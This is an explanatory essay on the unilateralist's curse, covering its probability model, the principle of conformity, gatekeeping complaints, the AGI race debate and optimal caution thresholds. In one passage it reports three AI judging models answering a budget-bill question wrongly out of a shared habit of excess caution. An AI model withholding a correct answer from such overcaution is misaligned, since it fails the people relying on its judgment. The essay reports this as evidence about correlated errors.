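# Telling principled restraint from gatekeeping when someone invokes the unilateralist's curse

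## The unilateralist's curse and the complaint that it is used to keep people out

The unilateralist's curse affects groups in which any one member can take a consequential step alone. Even when every member means well, such groups tend to take the step more often than is best, because the decision falls to whoever judges it most favourably. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account and includes an example about the climate. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Each considers the matter separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree. The most optimistic of the twenty estimates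 determined the outcome, even though no nation acted selfishly.

People also cite the curse in much smaller disputes, as a reason for someone else not to publish a finding, fund a project or start a campaign. The invoker is the person who cites it, and the proposer is the person who wants to act. Some proposers and onlookers suspect that invokers are protecting their own position. Judging that suspicion requires knowing what the argument establishes, which takes a little probability.

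### The model

Suppose N agents each consider the same initiative. None of them knows its true value for the common good, V*, which may be positive or negative. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus an independent random error, and each agent acts if her estimate is above zero.

Now suppose the initiative is in fact harmful, so that V* is below zero. An agent gets the sign wrong only if her error is bigger than −V*, big enough to lift a negative value above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error comes out at x or below. Then the chance that a given agent makes the mistake is

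p = 1 − F(−V*)

and, since all N agents avoid it with probability F(−V*)^N, the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

In this example, the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, so the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it. The table shows the result, along with the opposite mistake for an initiative with V* = 1.

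| Agents able to act | Chance that someone carries out a bad initiative (V* = −1) | Chance that everyone passes up a good one (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | practically zero |
| 20 | 97% | practically zero |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% at four agents. Strictly it falls a hair short there and passes at five, which changes nothing.)

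The right-hand column matters as much to the dispute as the middle one. When many people can act alone, someone will almost certainly try a good initiative, and any general policy of restraint makes that less likely.

A group's average estimate gets more accurate as the group grows, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority verdicts. But the highest estimate tends to overshoot the truth by more. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the most optimistic of four agents overshoots by about one standard deviation on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by nearly two. When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts. Auction theorists call the same pattern the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder has often overpaid because the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

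The size of the harm matters too. With five agents, someone carries out an initiative of value −0.5 about 84% of the time, one of value −2 about 11% of the time, and one of value −3 less than 1% of the time. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its chance of happening, is greatest at a value of around −1. So the curse mostly concerns initiatives that are moderately bad and hard to judge. Even the most optimistic of five people will rarely mistake a plainly terrible idea for a good one, unless the errors in judging it are large as well.

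*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral concern, illustrates the curse without using a bell curve. In its example, ten organisations share a goal, and each independently judges tricky questions correctly nine times in ten. The chance that all ten get a given question right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the right answer is to hold back, at least one will probably go ahead anyway.

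The calculations above concern imaginary agents, but real people seem, on the whole, not to correct for the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with laypeople. People typically acted alone too often, though reluctance to carry sole blame held them back somewhat when few could act and they knew the stakes were high. These results make it hard to dismiss the curse as an invention of the people who invoke it.

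### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can carry out an initiative, or spoil it, whatever the others think. Spoiling creates the same problem in reverse, since a lone veto leads to too little action. Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that someone acting for the common good in such a situation should reduce their likelihood of acting or blocking alone to a level that would be expected, in advance, to remove the curse.

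The principle sets a goal but leaves the means open, and it does not forbid acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to reach the goal and do not rank them, because the best one depends on who the agents are and whether they can communicate.

The obvious way to avoid the curse is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope that they will then agree. Often this is enough, but the agents may not know who the others are, and they can still disagree after sharing everything they know. Sometimes the disputed act is itself the release of information, such as a dangerous laboratory result, and consulting widely would release it.

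An agent who cannot consult anyone can still correct her own estimate. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids to what the item would be worth given that they won it. Similarly, the agent can estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that nobody else acts and her choice settles the outcome. If the others have considered the same question and declined, she has some evidence that her own estimate is too high. She should therefore require a more favourable estimate before acting than if she were the only person able to act. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do this calculation properly, because values are seldom easy to quantify and humans only approximate ideal reasoners.

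The remaining option is deference in action, in which the agent keeps her own view of the initiative but follows a law, a custom or a vote on whether to act on it. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". A dissenter who complies in this sense is still entitled to keep arguing.

Popular versions of the advice are sometimes broader than the paper's. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do the most good. Its *Unilateralist's curse* entry lists among its remedies a norm of deferring to the other members' "beliefs or actions". The paper does recommend that people correct their estimates for the curse, but adopting the group's beliefs is a different and larger demand. It also has a drawback by the argument's own reasoning, because people who have stopped forming separate judgments have less to pool.

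In *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, Scher shows how someone might invoke the curse in conversation. One of Scher's examples is shouting from the mountain tops that AI will kill everyone. Almost anybody could do this, and Scher says everybody else has thought of it too and largely decided against it. Someone whose proposal meets this reply may fairly wonder who "everybody else" is and whether they really considered it.

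### The complaint

In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) reports having seen people cite the curse to justify censorship when the likelier reason seemed to be protecting some interest group's power. Davis presents this as a suspicion and allows that it might be private paranoia if nobody else shares it. Davis also accepts the statistics behind the curse. The post's main contribution is to point out that a reviewer who can stop a publication alone is also in a unilateralist situation.

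In *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to keep someone else from doing something, and argues that in most areas independent action does far more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Hornbein thinks people already defer too readily, and that a general principle of conformity would hold them back further. Where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, Hornbein thinks the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. The post therefore ends by demanding that those who want others to hold back argue from specific harms instead of a vague heuristic.

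Asking objectors to name a specific harm is a good rule of debate, because the proposer can examine, answer or design around a specific harm, whereas "beware the curse" applies equally to every proposal. But the demand is too strong if it means that the statistical point should carry no weight. The curse applies when a proposer has already weighed the specific harms and misjudged them without being able to tell. If several competent people considered the same harms and declined to act, that is evidence of her mistake, beyond any argument they give. And in some cases, describing the harm would help to cause it.

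The claim that altruists are a minor factor is shakier, since Hornbein asserts it without a count. Lewis and colleagues open with an example that points the other way. A single team of researchers synthesised horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, and published the genome, making it available to everyone even if other researchers would have withheld it for biosecurity reasons. This one case shows that such things happen, but not how common they are.

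A third version of the complaint is about double standards. Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, wrote that a rank-and-file member who wants to try something risky has to beware of the "unilateralist curse" and "build consensus", while Open Philanthropy, the foundation that by Sempere's rough estimate directed about 90% of the movement's funding, could give $30 million to the AI company OpenAI on its own judgment. Sempere calls this hypocritical. The essay draws on personal experience and documents no specific case in which someone cited the curse and a proposer backed down, so it is better evidence of resentment than of how often this happens.

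Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, who devised the argument, raised the worry about power before any of these posts did. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, in a 2013 working-paper version, includes a short discussion headed "Empowering powerful groups". Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, each of whom could wreck it by walking out. If the bosses think of themselves as serving a common good and adopt the principle of conformity, the cartel holds together better, and everyone else is worse off. The published paper of 2016 no longer includes that discussion as a separate objection. In the mafia case the principle helps insiders stick together, while Davis is worried about insiders using it on somebody they would like to silence.

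### Soundness, motive and effect

The complaint mixes three separate questions: whether the argument is sound in this case, why the person invoked it, and how invoking it affects who may act.

Whether an appeal to the curse is sound depends on both the model and how well it fits the case. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) says that the argument is true, then discusses where it matters in practice. In one of his examples, a researcher's computer screening turns up a promising anti-malaria molecule with possible side effects. Many rivals are running similar screens, so the curse seems to apply. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because drug development has many later stages devoted to catching such problems. Someone who invokes the curse can therefore state the mathematics correctly and still be wrong about the case. They can also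 misread the formula, which assumes that the initiative is harmful and gives the chance that someone acts. The chance that an initiative is harmful given that someone wants to act is a different quantity, which also depends on how often initiatives of that kind turn out well and on what the other agents know.

People who complain of gatekeeping object most strongly to the invoker's motive, but whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on the motive of the person making it. A laboratory that asks a rival not to publish the genome of a dangerous virus may be delighted to keep its lead, but publishing the genome would be just as dangerous. Motive does matter when an appeal rests on the invoker's word. Scher advises that if the people holding back cannot explain why, because the explanation would itself be hazardous, a proposer should probably just trust their judgment. The proposer then has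 no argument to inspect, so it is fair to ask what those people stand to gain.

The effect of invoking the curse is a separate matter, and it can be bad even when the argument is sound and everybody is honest. Suppose five donors who assess projects separately merge into a single fund to escape the curse, and assume, in favor of the old arrangement, that the fund judges no better than one of the donors did. By the figures in the table, a bad project's chance of finding a backer falls from 58% to 16%, which is a large gain. But a good project's chance of finding none rises from one in ten thousand to about one in six, and its founder now has nobody else to ask. Whoever runs the fund also gains, without having sought it, a power over newcomers that no single donor had. Krasodomski (2026) makes the same distinction between soundness and effect on another subject in *Is AI really getting out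 of control?*, urging readers to take a warning from the AI company Anthropic seriously but not to let it serve as cover for entrenching American AI laboratories.

For these reasons, it helps to define misuse without reference to anyone's intentions. An appeal to the curse is principled restraint if the curse fits the case and the person invoking it asks for no more caution than the argument supports and accepts the same restraint. It is gatekeeping if it restricts who may act more than reducing error requires, even if nobody intended that. Some of the people Davis suspects could therefore be gatekeeping in good faith, and someone with bad motives could happen to ask for the right amount of restraint.

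A defender of the argument can reply to the complaint in three ways. The first is that the argument raises the bar for action only modestly, so it cannot justify shutting many people out. The second is that it does not specify whom to defer to, so it gives no particular group any authority. The third is that it concerns only irreversible acts, so it leaves most projects alone. Even if all three replies are right, someone could cite the argument to demand far more than it supports, so each appeal to it still needs checking. Two promising signs of misuse are that the person invoking the argument gives up nothing under the restraint they recommend, or that the dissenters know something relevant that nobody on the other side has bothered to hear.

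## Check that the case meets the argument's conditions

An appeal to the curse depends on a model that may not fit the dispute at hand. Bostrom and colleagues assume that separate agents share an aim and make independent errors, and that the initiative is worth the same whoever carries it out. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adapts their account into six conditions. (Its author is a Senior Research Fellow in philosophy at Oxford, according to *Introduction to Meditations on Digital Minds*.) Two of the six make explicit what Bostrom and colleagues mostly take for granted: the outcome must matter a good deal to the shared goal, and everyone must be uncertain whether it would be good. The sixth, that action becomes likelier than is best as the number of agents grows, follows from the others, so it needs no separate check.

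The paper and the essay together yield seven questions. For each one, the table gives a case where the answer is no and the appeal fails.

| Question | A case in which the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Could several people have done it alone? | A hospital's only pathologist wants to report a pattern of deaths. Nobody else has seen the records. |
| Do they want the same thing? | Four shopkeepers object when a fifth plans to cut prices. |
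| Does the outcome matter much to their shared goal? | An inventor spends her own savings on a battery design that other engineers dismissed. |
| Is it uncertain whether the step is good? | Ten neighbours leave a storm drain blocked. They all know that clearing it would help, and nobody wants the job. |
| Is it worth the same whoever does it? | Four small hospitals decline to offer a difficult heart operation. The fifth has a team that performs 300 a year. |
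| Are their errors at least partly independent? | Five investors turn down a project after reading the same faulty cost estimate. |
| Does each act on her own first judgment? | A researcher has already consulted every rival laboratory and raised her own bar for publishing. |

### Who could have acted

If only the proposer had the means to act, everyone else's inaction carries no information about what they thought, because they couldn't have acted even if they had wanted to. This matters for an awkward example in the 2013 version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper. Their principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. In a note, they allow that this may not have been a true unilateralist situation, since it is unclear that many other people could have done what Galileo did.

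But people sometimes lack the means to act because they had already decided against acting. A country that studied a weapon, thought it was a bad idea and never built the factories can't make the weapon today, but its decision is still evidence against making it.

Some of the problem can remain even when no member of the group can act alone. Suppose that it takes two organisations out of ten to start a campaign, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that at least two will favour it is about 26%. That is much lower than the 65% chance of a mistaken campaign if one organisation were enough to start it, but higher than the 10% chance if a single organisation decided for everyone.

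In the table's heart operation example, the identity of the actor helps the proposer's case. The small hospitals judged that the operation would go badly in their own hands, which is little evidence of how it would go at the fifth. But the same condition can also fail in a way that hurts the proposer's case. According to the essay on digital minds, error-prone people are more likely both to misjudge an initiative and to bungle it, so initiatives that go ahead against general advice may also be carried out worse than average. Since almost any proposer can believe that she is the exception, it is reasonable to ask for a track record that others can inspect.

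### Whether everyone wants the same thing

In the model, every agent estimates the same quantity, the initiative's value for the common good. This is why the nineteen nations that decline to cool the planet give the twentieth a reason to doubt its own estimate. If the agents value different things, they are estimating different quantities, and a refusal shows only that the initiative doesn't suit the agent refusing.

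*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines sharing an aim as having identical preferences over outcomes, which is stricter than the everyday sense. Two people who want the same prize do not share an aim by this definition, because each prefers a different winner. Even teammates who want to win the match may not share one, because each may hope to score the deciding point.

Suppose any of five villages around a lake could release a new species of fish into it. In one version, all five want a healthy lake, and four think the new fish would wipe out the native ones. The unilateralist's curse explains why the fifth village is probably making a mistake if it releases the fish anyway.

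Now suppose instead that four villages live by catching the native fish, and the fifth wants to attract sport anglers. Everyone agrees about what the new species would do. The fifth village learns nothing from the four refusals, and would learn nothing from more of them, because the villages' interests conflict. The same is true when their values conflict.

Or suppose that all five villages would rather leave the lake alone, but the first to stock it will get the hotels, and each expects a neighbour to do so soon. Then a village may release the fish to avoid losing the race, even if it fully agrees with its neighbours about the harm.

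To tell these situations apart, it helps to ask what would happen if everyone learned exactly what the initiative would do. A dispute caused by error would end. A conflict over values or interests would continue, and so would a race, though all the racers would regret the result. Shared evidence and a higher bar for action help with error, while a conflict calls for bargaining, a vote or a law, and a race calls for an agreement that binds everyone. Asking one racer to be humbler about her estimate does little, because her estimate may already be accurate.

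Real disputes often mix conflicting interests with different estimates of the common good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block most resolutions. They presume that some vetoes reflect national interests and allow that others may reflect different estimates of the common good. Governments often defend vetoes by appealing to the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it said that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would impede peace talks. An outsider therefore can't tell from the stated reason alone what motivates an objection. Asking what evidence would change the objector's mind is more informative. If no fact about the consequences would, the objection probably isn't based on an estimate of them.

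Scher blurs this condition by listing "different moral judgements" among the sources of uncertainty that produce the curse. Someone who thinks moral questions have right answers, and that people are fallible about them, can reasonably treat the moral disagreement of nine colleagues as evidence that she is wrong. But people brought up in the same tradition or trained in the same profession tend to share their moral mistakes, so nine such judgments may be little better evidence than one. An invoker who relies on moral agreement should also say so, because the proposer may have thought the dispute was about facts. Lewis and colleagues gave the people in their experiments the same goal and different information, so their results show how people handle uncertainty about facts, not moral disagreement.

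When aims differ, the person invoking the curse may still have a good complaint. The village that wants sport anglers would be harming four others without their consent, which is a serious objection about fairness. The number of villages opposed strengthens that objection because more people would suffer, but it isn't evidence that the fifth village has misjudged its own interests.

### A disputed case: the pace of AI development

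An exchange on the EA Forum in May 2025 shows how hard this sorting can be. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argued for holding off on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the smartest humans at nearly everything. Sharpe described AGI development as a coordination problem in which everyone might privately agree that racing ahead is madness, but nobody wants to be the one urging caution.

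Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment, arguing that a system that destroyed the world would also kill the engineers and investors behind it, so they could not shift the harm onto outsiders as a polluting factory does. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people far beyond the company that succeeded first. Barnett concluded that each company already considers much of what society would. Companies appear to be racing because they disagree about how much economic growth matters and how sharply risk rises as AI gets more capable.

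Carl Shulman replied that the private gains are large. A company whose models are months behind may lose money on its sales while competitors earn margins of 50%, and some leaders fear what a rival would do with the power. Each company also counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors are already creating. This can lead to a bad outcome even if no company makes an error. Suppose ten companies each add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and any company that stays out will go bankrupt. Each might accept the point it adds, but together they create a risk of about 10%, which all ten might have paid to avoid.

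The disagreement depends on how much of the gain goes to whoever is ahead. Barnett is right that a catastrophe would spare nobody, but that aligns private and social interests only if the benefits are spread about as widely as the danger. Shulman's point about margins makes that doubtful, although it is an illustration, not a measurement. Shulman also expects most company leaders who believe they may succeed would want a year or two for safety testing if competition allowed it. Wanting restraint that binds everyone while refusing to hold back alone is typical of a race. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether such restraint is so hard to arrange, and points to four people who seem to have given in to the arms race while saying that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

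The curse still plays some part in both accounts. The disagreement that Barnett describes is partly about values (how much growth matters) and partly about facts (how sharply the risk rises). If fast development is in fact harmful, the company with the most optimistic forecast will tend to set the pace, as the model predicts. Shulman adds that the least worried companies raise the level of risk that everyone else then takes as given.

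Someone who invokes the curse against an AI company can therefore fairly ask it to discount its own forecasts. Whether the company should also stop alone is a separate question. That depends on what its rivals would do, and the curse has no bearing on that. Shulman argues that a slowdown by the United States alone would narrow its lead over China and leave less room for safety work at the critical time. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might slow down too, because it would be in less of a hurry or because it had been copying American models.

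### Whether the refusals are separate evidence

The unilateralist's curse disappears in a group whose members always err together, because an extra member adds no extra chance of a mistake. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, gives the arithmetic for two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one belief is wrong 36% of the time. If the errors always occur together, the figure is 20%, the same as for one belief alone. Ten refusals from people who share the same errors may likewise amount to only one piece of evidence.

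In most groups, the agents' errors are partly correlated. The earlier table includes a bad initiative of value −1, which at least one of five independent agents carries out 58% of the time. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to about 41%, which is still far above the 16% for a single agent. Partial independence is therefore enough for the curse to occur.

Shared errors also weaken the evidence that a majority provides. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three AI models that judged a question about a US budget bill. They had to decide whether the bill would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. All three saw figures implying cuts of roughly $825 billion, and all three still answered no, because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill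 had become law. The correct answer was yes. The models had not influenced one another; they simply shared a habit of caution. A fourth judge who answered yes would have been alone, and right. (People who copy each other's judgments can produce the same false unanimity.)

A shared bias towards action is another separate problem. Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version that if a whole profession is too optimistic, even a lone agent may go ahead with something quite harmful, for reasons unrelated to the curse. Counting how many people could have acted won't reveal this optimism, and the remedy is to correct it.

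The remaining condition is that agents act on their first impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out what happens when they instead ask what it would mean if everyone else had declined. In its example, fifteen agents must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or harmful. Their impressions are right 75% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The post finds that an agent with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time. By its formulas, a harmful paper then gets published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all the agents follow their impressions, but a good paper goes unpublished about 18% of the time.

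Few people randomise their decisions in this way, but the example shows why a proposer who has already lowered her estimate to allow for the others' silence shouldn't have to lower it again when someone mentions the curse. The invoker can ask how she arrived at her estimate to find out whether she has already made this adjustment.

### Whether something else would catch the mistake

Armstrong's main practical point is that a case can pass all these checks and still give little cause for worry, because other people may stop a bad initiative before it does harm. People compete with or oppose one another in courts, markets, politics and academic life, and these systems can produce good results even when many of the participants are wrong. An entrepreneur who backs an idea that most people think worthless will probably fail, and the curse is a fair warning to her. That doesn't mean she shouldn't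 try, since a market economy depends on people who take such risks.

Armstrong's example of the anti-malaria molecule works because the later tests look for what the researcher may have underestimated, happen before the drug goes on sale, and can end the project. Suppose that five researchers could each send a bad molecule on to testing, and that at least one does so 58% of the time, as in the model. If testing catches 95% of bad molecules, this one reaches the market about 3% of the time. The 95% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If testing catches only half, the figure is 29%. Even when testing catches the mistake, it costs money and exposes volunteers to the drug.

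That protection disappears if the same software finds a potent poison and the researcher wants to post its structure online. The trials that would have stopped a dangerous medicine do not apply to a web page, and nobody would be able to keep the post from a reader who means harm. The many safety checks in drug development would be a poor excuse for posting it.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society lacks suitable protection, and gives three such areas. One is tail risk, the small chance of an extreme disaster. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them had safeguards, including internal reviews and reviews by researchers with similar priorities. But those safeguards were designed for ordinary research, and there was no reason to think they could handle the risk of a pandemic.

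Another is any area with weak regulation. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to control pollution, so nobody was likely to catch the mistake of putting lead in petrol, and the fuel's designer should have taken much more care. The same applies today where a regulator is corrupt, badly run or influenced by the industry it oversees.

New technologies are the third area, since rules for them seldom exist in advance. Armstrong argues that a very large technology company can release a product to a huge number of people at once, and if the product is popular, governments may be unable to withdraw it even if it badly harms some group. A small company's product is easier to regulate afterwards, so contrary to the usual suspicion of small outsiders, the small company has less need to worry about the curse. This reasoning assumes the harm can be undone. In 2016 Armstrong put future AI in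 all three areas.

Armstrong gives examples but does not count how often institutions catch such errors, so the general claim that they do is weaker than the advice about where to look. In a particular dispute, the proposer should be able to say who would catch the error, how they would catch it in time, and what power they have to stop the project. If she can, she has a good answer to the curse, but it is not enough to say that regulators exist, since the designer of leaded petrol could have said the same.

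### When the conditions hold only in part

The conditions in the essay on digital minds need only be "met or met near enough". That is sensible, since no real group matches the model exactly, but it could let someone invoking the curse dismiss a serious mismatch. It is safer to assess how much evidence each refusal provides.

Suppose that ten foundations have turned down a project and an eleventh wants to fund it. Someone invokes the unilateralist's curse and tells the eleventh that the ten refusals should settle the matter. Three of the ten turn out to work only in other countries; they could not have paid for the project and never assessed it. Two support a competing project and would lose out if this one succeeded. Three relied on a report by the same outside reviewer, so their refusals together are little more evidence than one would be. The last two made their own assessments.

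This leaves about three separate refusals, so the eleventh foundation is in a group of roughly four. In the model, a project of value −1 would find a backer about 85% of the time among eleven independent funders, and about 50% of the time among four. The eleventh foundation still has a reason to be more careful than if it were alone, but a weaker one than the invoker claimed. It should also get the reviewer's report. If the reviewer found a real flaw, that is a reason to decline, however many foundations relied on the report.

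## Work out how much extra caution the argument supports

The eleventh foundation has some reason to be careful, but it still has to decide how careful to be. A defender of the unilateralist's curse argument can answer the charge of gatekeeping by saying that a proposer only needs to be somewhat surer than usual before acting, and that this slightly higher standard doesn't exclude anyone.

Armstrong comes close to this view in arguing that a large technology company should take the curse into account before releasing a product. The company shouldn't rely on its own first judgment, but it needn't drop the product either. Armstrong gives no figure for the extra caution. By contrast, Bostrom and colleagues do give figures, and they write that even in a small group it is rational to be "far more cautious" than a single agent would be. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends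 a higher bar for people who cannot consult anyone, but acknowledges that this gives them little guidance on where to set it. Any claim that the extra caution is "modest" therefore needs to be checked against the figures.

### Judging as if nobody else will act

The calculation starts from how careful bidders behave in auctions. Suppose four dealers make sealed bids for a crate of old coins, which will fetch the same price whoever resells it. Each dealer's estimate is typically off by about $100, and one of them estimates that the crate is worth $1,000. If the others also bid in line with their estimates, she will win only if hers is the highest, and the highest of four such estimates is about $100 too high on average. So if she wins, the crate is probably worth closer to $900, and she should bid no more than that. Economists call this adjustment bid shading, and she makes it before she knows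 anything about the other bids.

A proposer can discount her estimate for the same reason. Her choice matters only if everyone else holds back, because otherwise someone else will carry out the initiative anyway. She should therefore judge the initiative on the assumption that everyone else has held back.

The essay on digital minds also applies this reasoning to timing. A campaigner who would launch a movement years before anybody else should discount her judgment heavily, because if her choice decides the timing, the launch is probably much too early. She should discount it less if she would launch only shortly before the others. A note in the essay adds that the reasoning may need qualifying when several people's actions matter only in combination and one person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

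### Where the bar should be

To put a number on the discount, Bostrom and colleagues add one assumption to the basic model. Before anyone has looked into them, initiatives of this kind are worth zero on average, and their true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 1 as well. Every agent acts if her estimate is above the same bar, T. The group's expected result is then

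∫ v · P(v) · [1 − F(T − v)^N] dv,

where P(v) is the probability density of the true value v, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one of the N estimates is above T.

Now imagine raising the bar by a hair. This changes the outcome only if one agent's estimate was just above the old bar and all the other estimates were below it. If initiatives in that position do harm on average, raising the bar was an improvement. If they do good on average, it was a mistake. At the best bar the average is exactly zero:

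E[V* | own estimate = T, all others below T] = 0.

This is the decisive case again, written as an equation. For two agents, the solution is T = 0.54. High estimates are partly luck, and here the errors are as large as the real differences between initiatives, so a proposer whose estimate is 0.54 should halve it to 0.27. Then she supposes that the other agent's estimate was below 0.54, which lowers hers by another 0.27, to zero. If her original estimate were any lower, she should expect acting to do harm.

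For four agents the bar is 1. An estimate can be converted into a level of confidence. A proposer who considers only her own estimate should be about 65% sure that the initiative is good if that estimate is 0.54, and about 76% sure if it is 1. If she were the only person able to act, anything above 50% would be enough.

The table extends the calculation to larger groups. Its last column shows what share of the initiatives that an agent estimates to have a value above zero also clear the bar.

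| Agents able to act | Bar for the estimate | How sure she must be, on her own evidence | Promising initiatives she still carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | all |
| 2 | 0.54 | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 76% | 48% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 86% | 29% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 90% | 19% |
| 100 | 2.49 | 96% | 8% |

The extra caution in the second row can fairly be called "modest", but in a group of four each agent has to drop about half of the initiatives she would have carried out alone, and in a group of twenty, four out of five. A proposer who is told that the curse raises the bar "a little" and then finds that it rules out most of her plans can justifiably feel misled.

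The group misses far fewer good initiatives than each member does. With four agents and no correction, someone carries out the bad initiative of value −1 about half the time. Setting the bar at 1 cuts this to 9%, but everyone then passes up the good initiative of value +1 about 6% of the time, compared with almost never before. With twenty agents, the correction cuts the chance that someone carries out the bad initiative from 97% to about 4%, and the group misses the good one only about 1% of the time. Each agent can be strict because any of the nineteen others might still recognise a good project. Someone who invokes the curse to stop the group altogether is asking for something different from this correction, since stopping would lose every good initiative as well.

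The confidence required also rises slowly once the group is large. Doubling the group from ten to twenty adds only four percentage points. A proposer who can't tell whether ten or twenty others could have acted can still set a reasonable bar, and arguing over the exact count is mostly a waste of time. The difference between two and ten matters much more.

### What moves the bar

These figures depend on simplifying assumptions. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the 2013 version that real agents are likely to start from different expectations, share some of their information and be unsure how many others there are. A model that included all of this would be far more complicated, but changing one assumption at a time shows how each affects the group of four.

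If the errors are half as large, the bar drops from 1 to 0.51, but the confidence required rises from 76% to 82%, because the other three have also become better judges and their silence is stronger evidence against the initiative. The proposer still gives up less than before. Better evidence makes her confident more often, so she carries out 65% of the initiatives that look good to her, up from 48%. Someone who quotes only the required confidence or only the share carried out can make the same demand sound harsh or mild.

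Proposers can do some things to reduce their own risk of error. The essay on digital minds supposes that internal criticism of a plan could cut its ten organisations' 10% error rate by three percentage points, and that outside criticism could cut it by another four. The chance that all ten get a question right then rises from about 35% to about 74%. The sizes of these improvements are made up, but the example suggests that asking the proposer to let outsiders criticise the plan first is better than just saying "don't".

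The bar is also lower when the agents' errors are correlated. If the four agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bar is about 0.72, and the proposer needs to be about 69% sure. For this calculation, four people who trained together and read the same reports are closer to two independent agents than to four.

The right amount of caution also depends on how similar projects have turned out. If such projects are worth +0.5 on average instead of zero, the bar for four independent agents falls to about 0.76, and each agent carries out about 43% of the projects she considers, up from 24%. Someone who invokes the curse using the standard figures is therefore asking for too much caution in a field where most projects turn out well, and too little where most turn out badly.

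### When the evidence is a plain yes or no

Often people don't have an estimate that can be slightly or strongly favourable, only a sense that something is a good idea or that it isn't. A fixed bar then helps little, because every favourable impression is equally strong. Bostrom and colleagues noticed this in 2013 and gave an example in which each agent sees a green light that is right 75% of the time. The group does better if agents act on the light only sometimes, and less often the more agents there are.

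*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works this out with a model from the study of juries. Where a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that, if her vote matters, the other eleven must have seen something convincing, and so vote to convict despite them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that such reasoning can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common. Larger juries may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

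A group of scientists who could each publish a risky paper has the same structure, because the paper stays unpublished only if they are unanimous in keeping quiet. Write n for the number of scientists and p for the chance that any one scientist's impression is right. As before, the paper is equally likely to be good or harmful. Suppose they all follow the simple rule of publishing if their impression is favourable. One scientist with a favourable impression thinks about the decisive case. The other n − 1 have stayed silent, so under this rule they must all have had unfavourable impressions. Her own impression cancels one of theirs, and n − 2 are left over:

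P(good) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n−2)).

With three scientists and p = 75%, the paper has a 25% chance of being good. With fifteen, the chance is less than one in a million. She ought to keep quiet. If everyone else follows their impressions, she does better by not following hers, so the simple rule is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own).

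But it doesn't work for everyone to stay silent regardless of their impression, because the others' silence would then carry no information about the paper. Her favourable impression would still be right 75% of the time, so she should publish.

The stable answer lies in between. Each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with some probability r, chosen so that the silence of the others is just informative enough to bring her back to even odds. If the paper is good, any one colleague stays silent with probability 1 − rp. If it is harmful, the probability is 1 − r(1 − p). Her odds are even when

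p(1 − rp)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − r(1 − p))^(n−1),

and, for three or more scientists, solving for r gives

r = (R − 1) / (pR − (1 − p)), where R = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(n−1)).

With fifteen scientists and p = 75%, R is the fourteenth root of 3, or about 1.082, which gives the post's figure of about 15%. The next table compares this strategy with the simple rule and a majority vote, assuming that impressions are right 75% of the time and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

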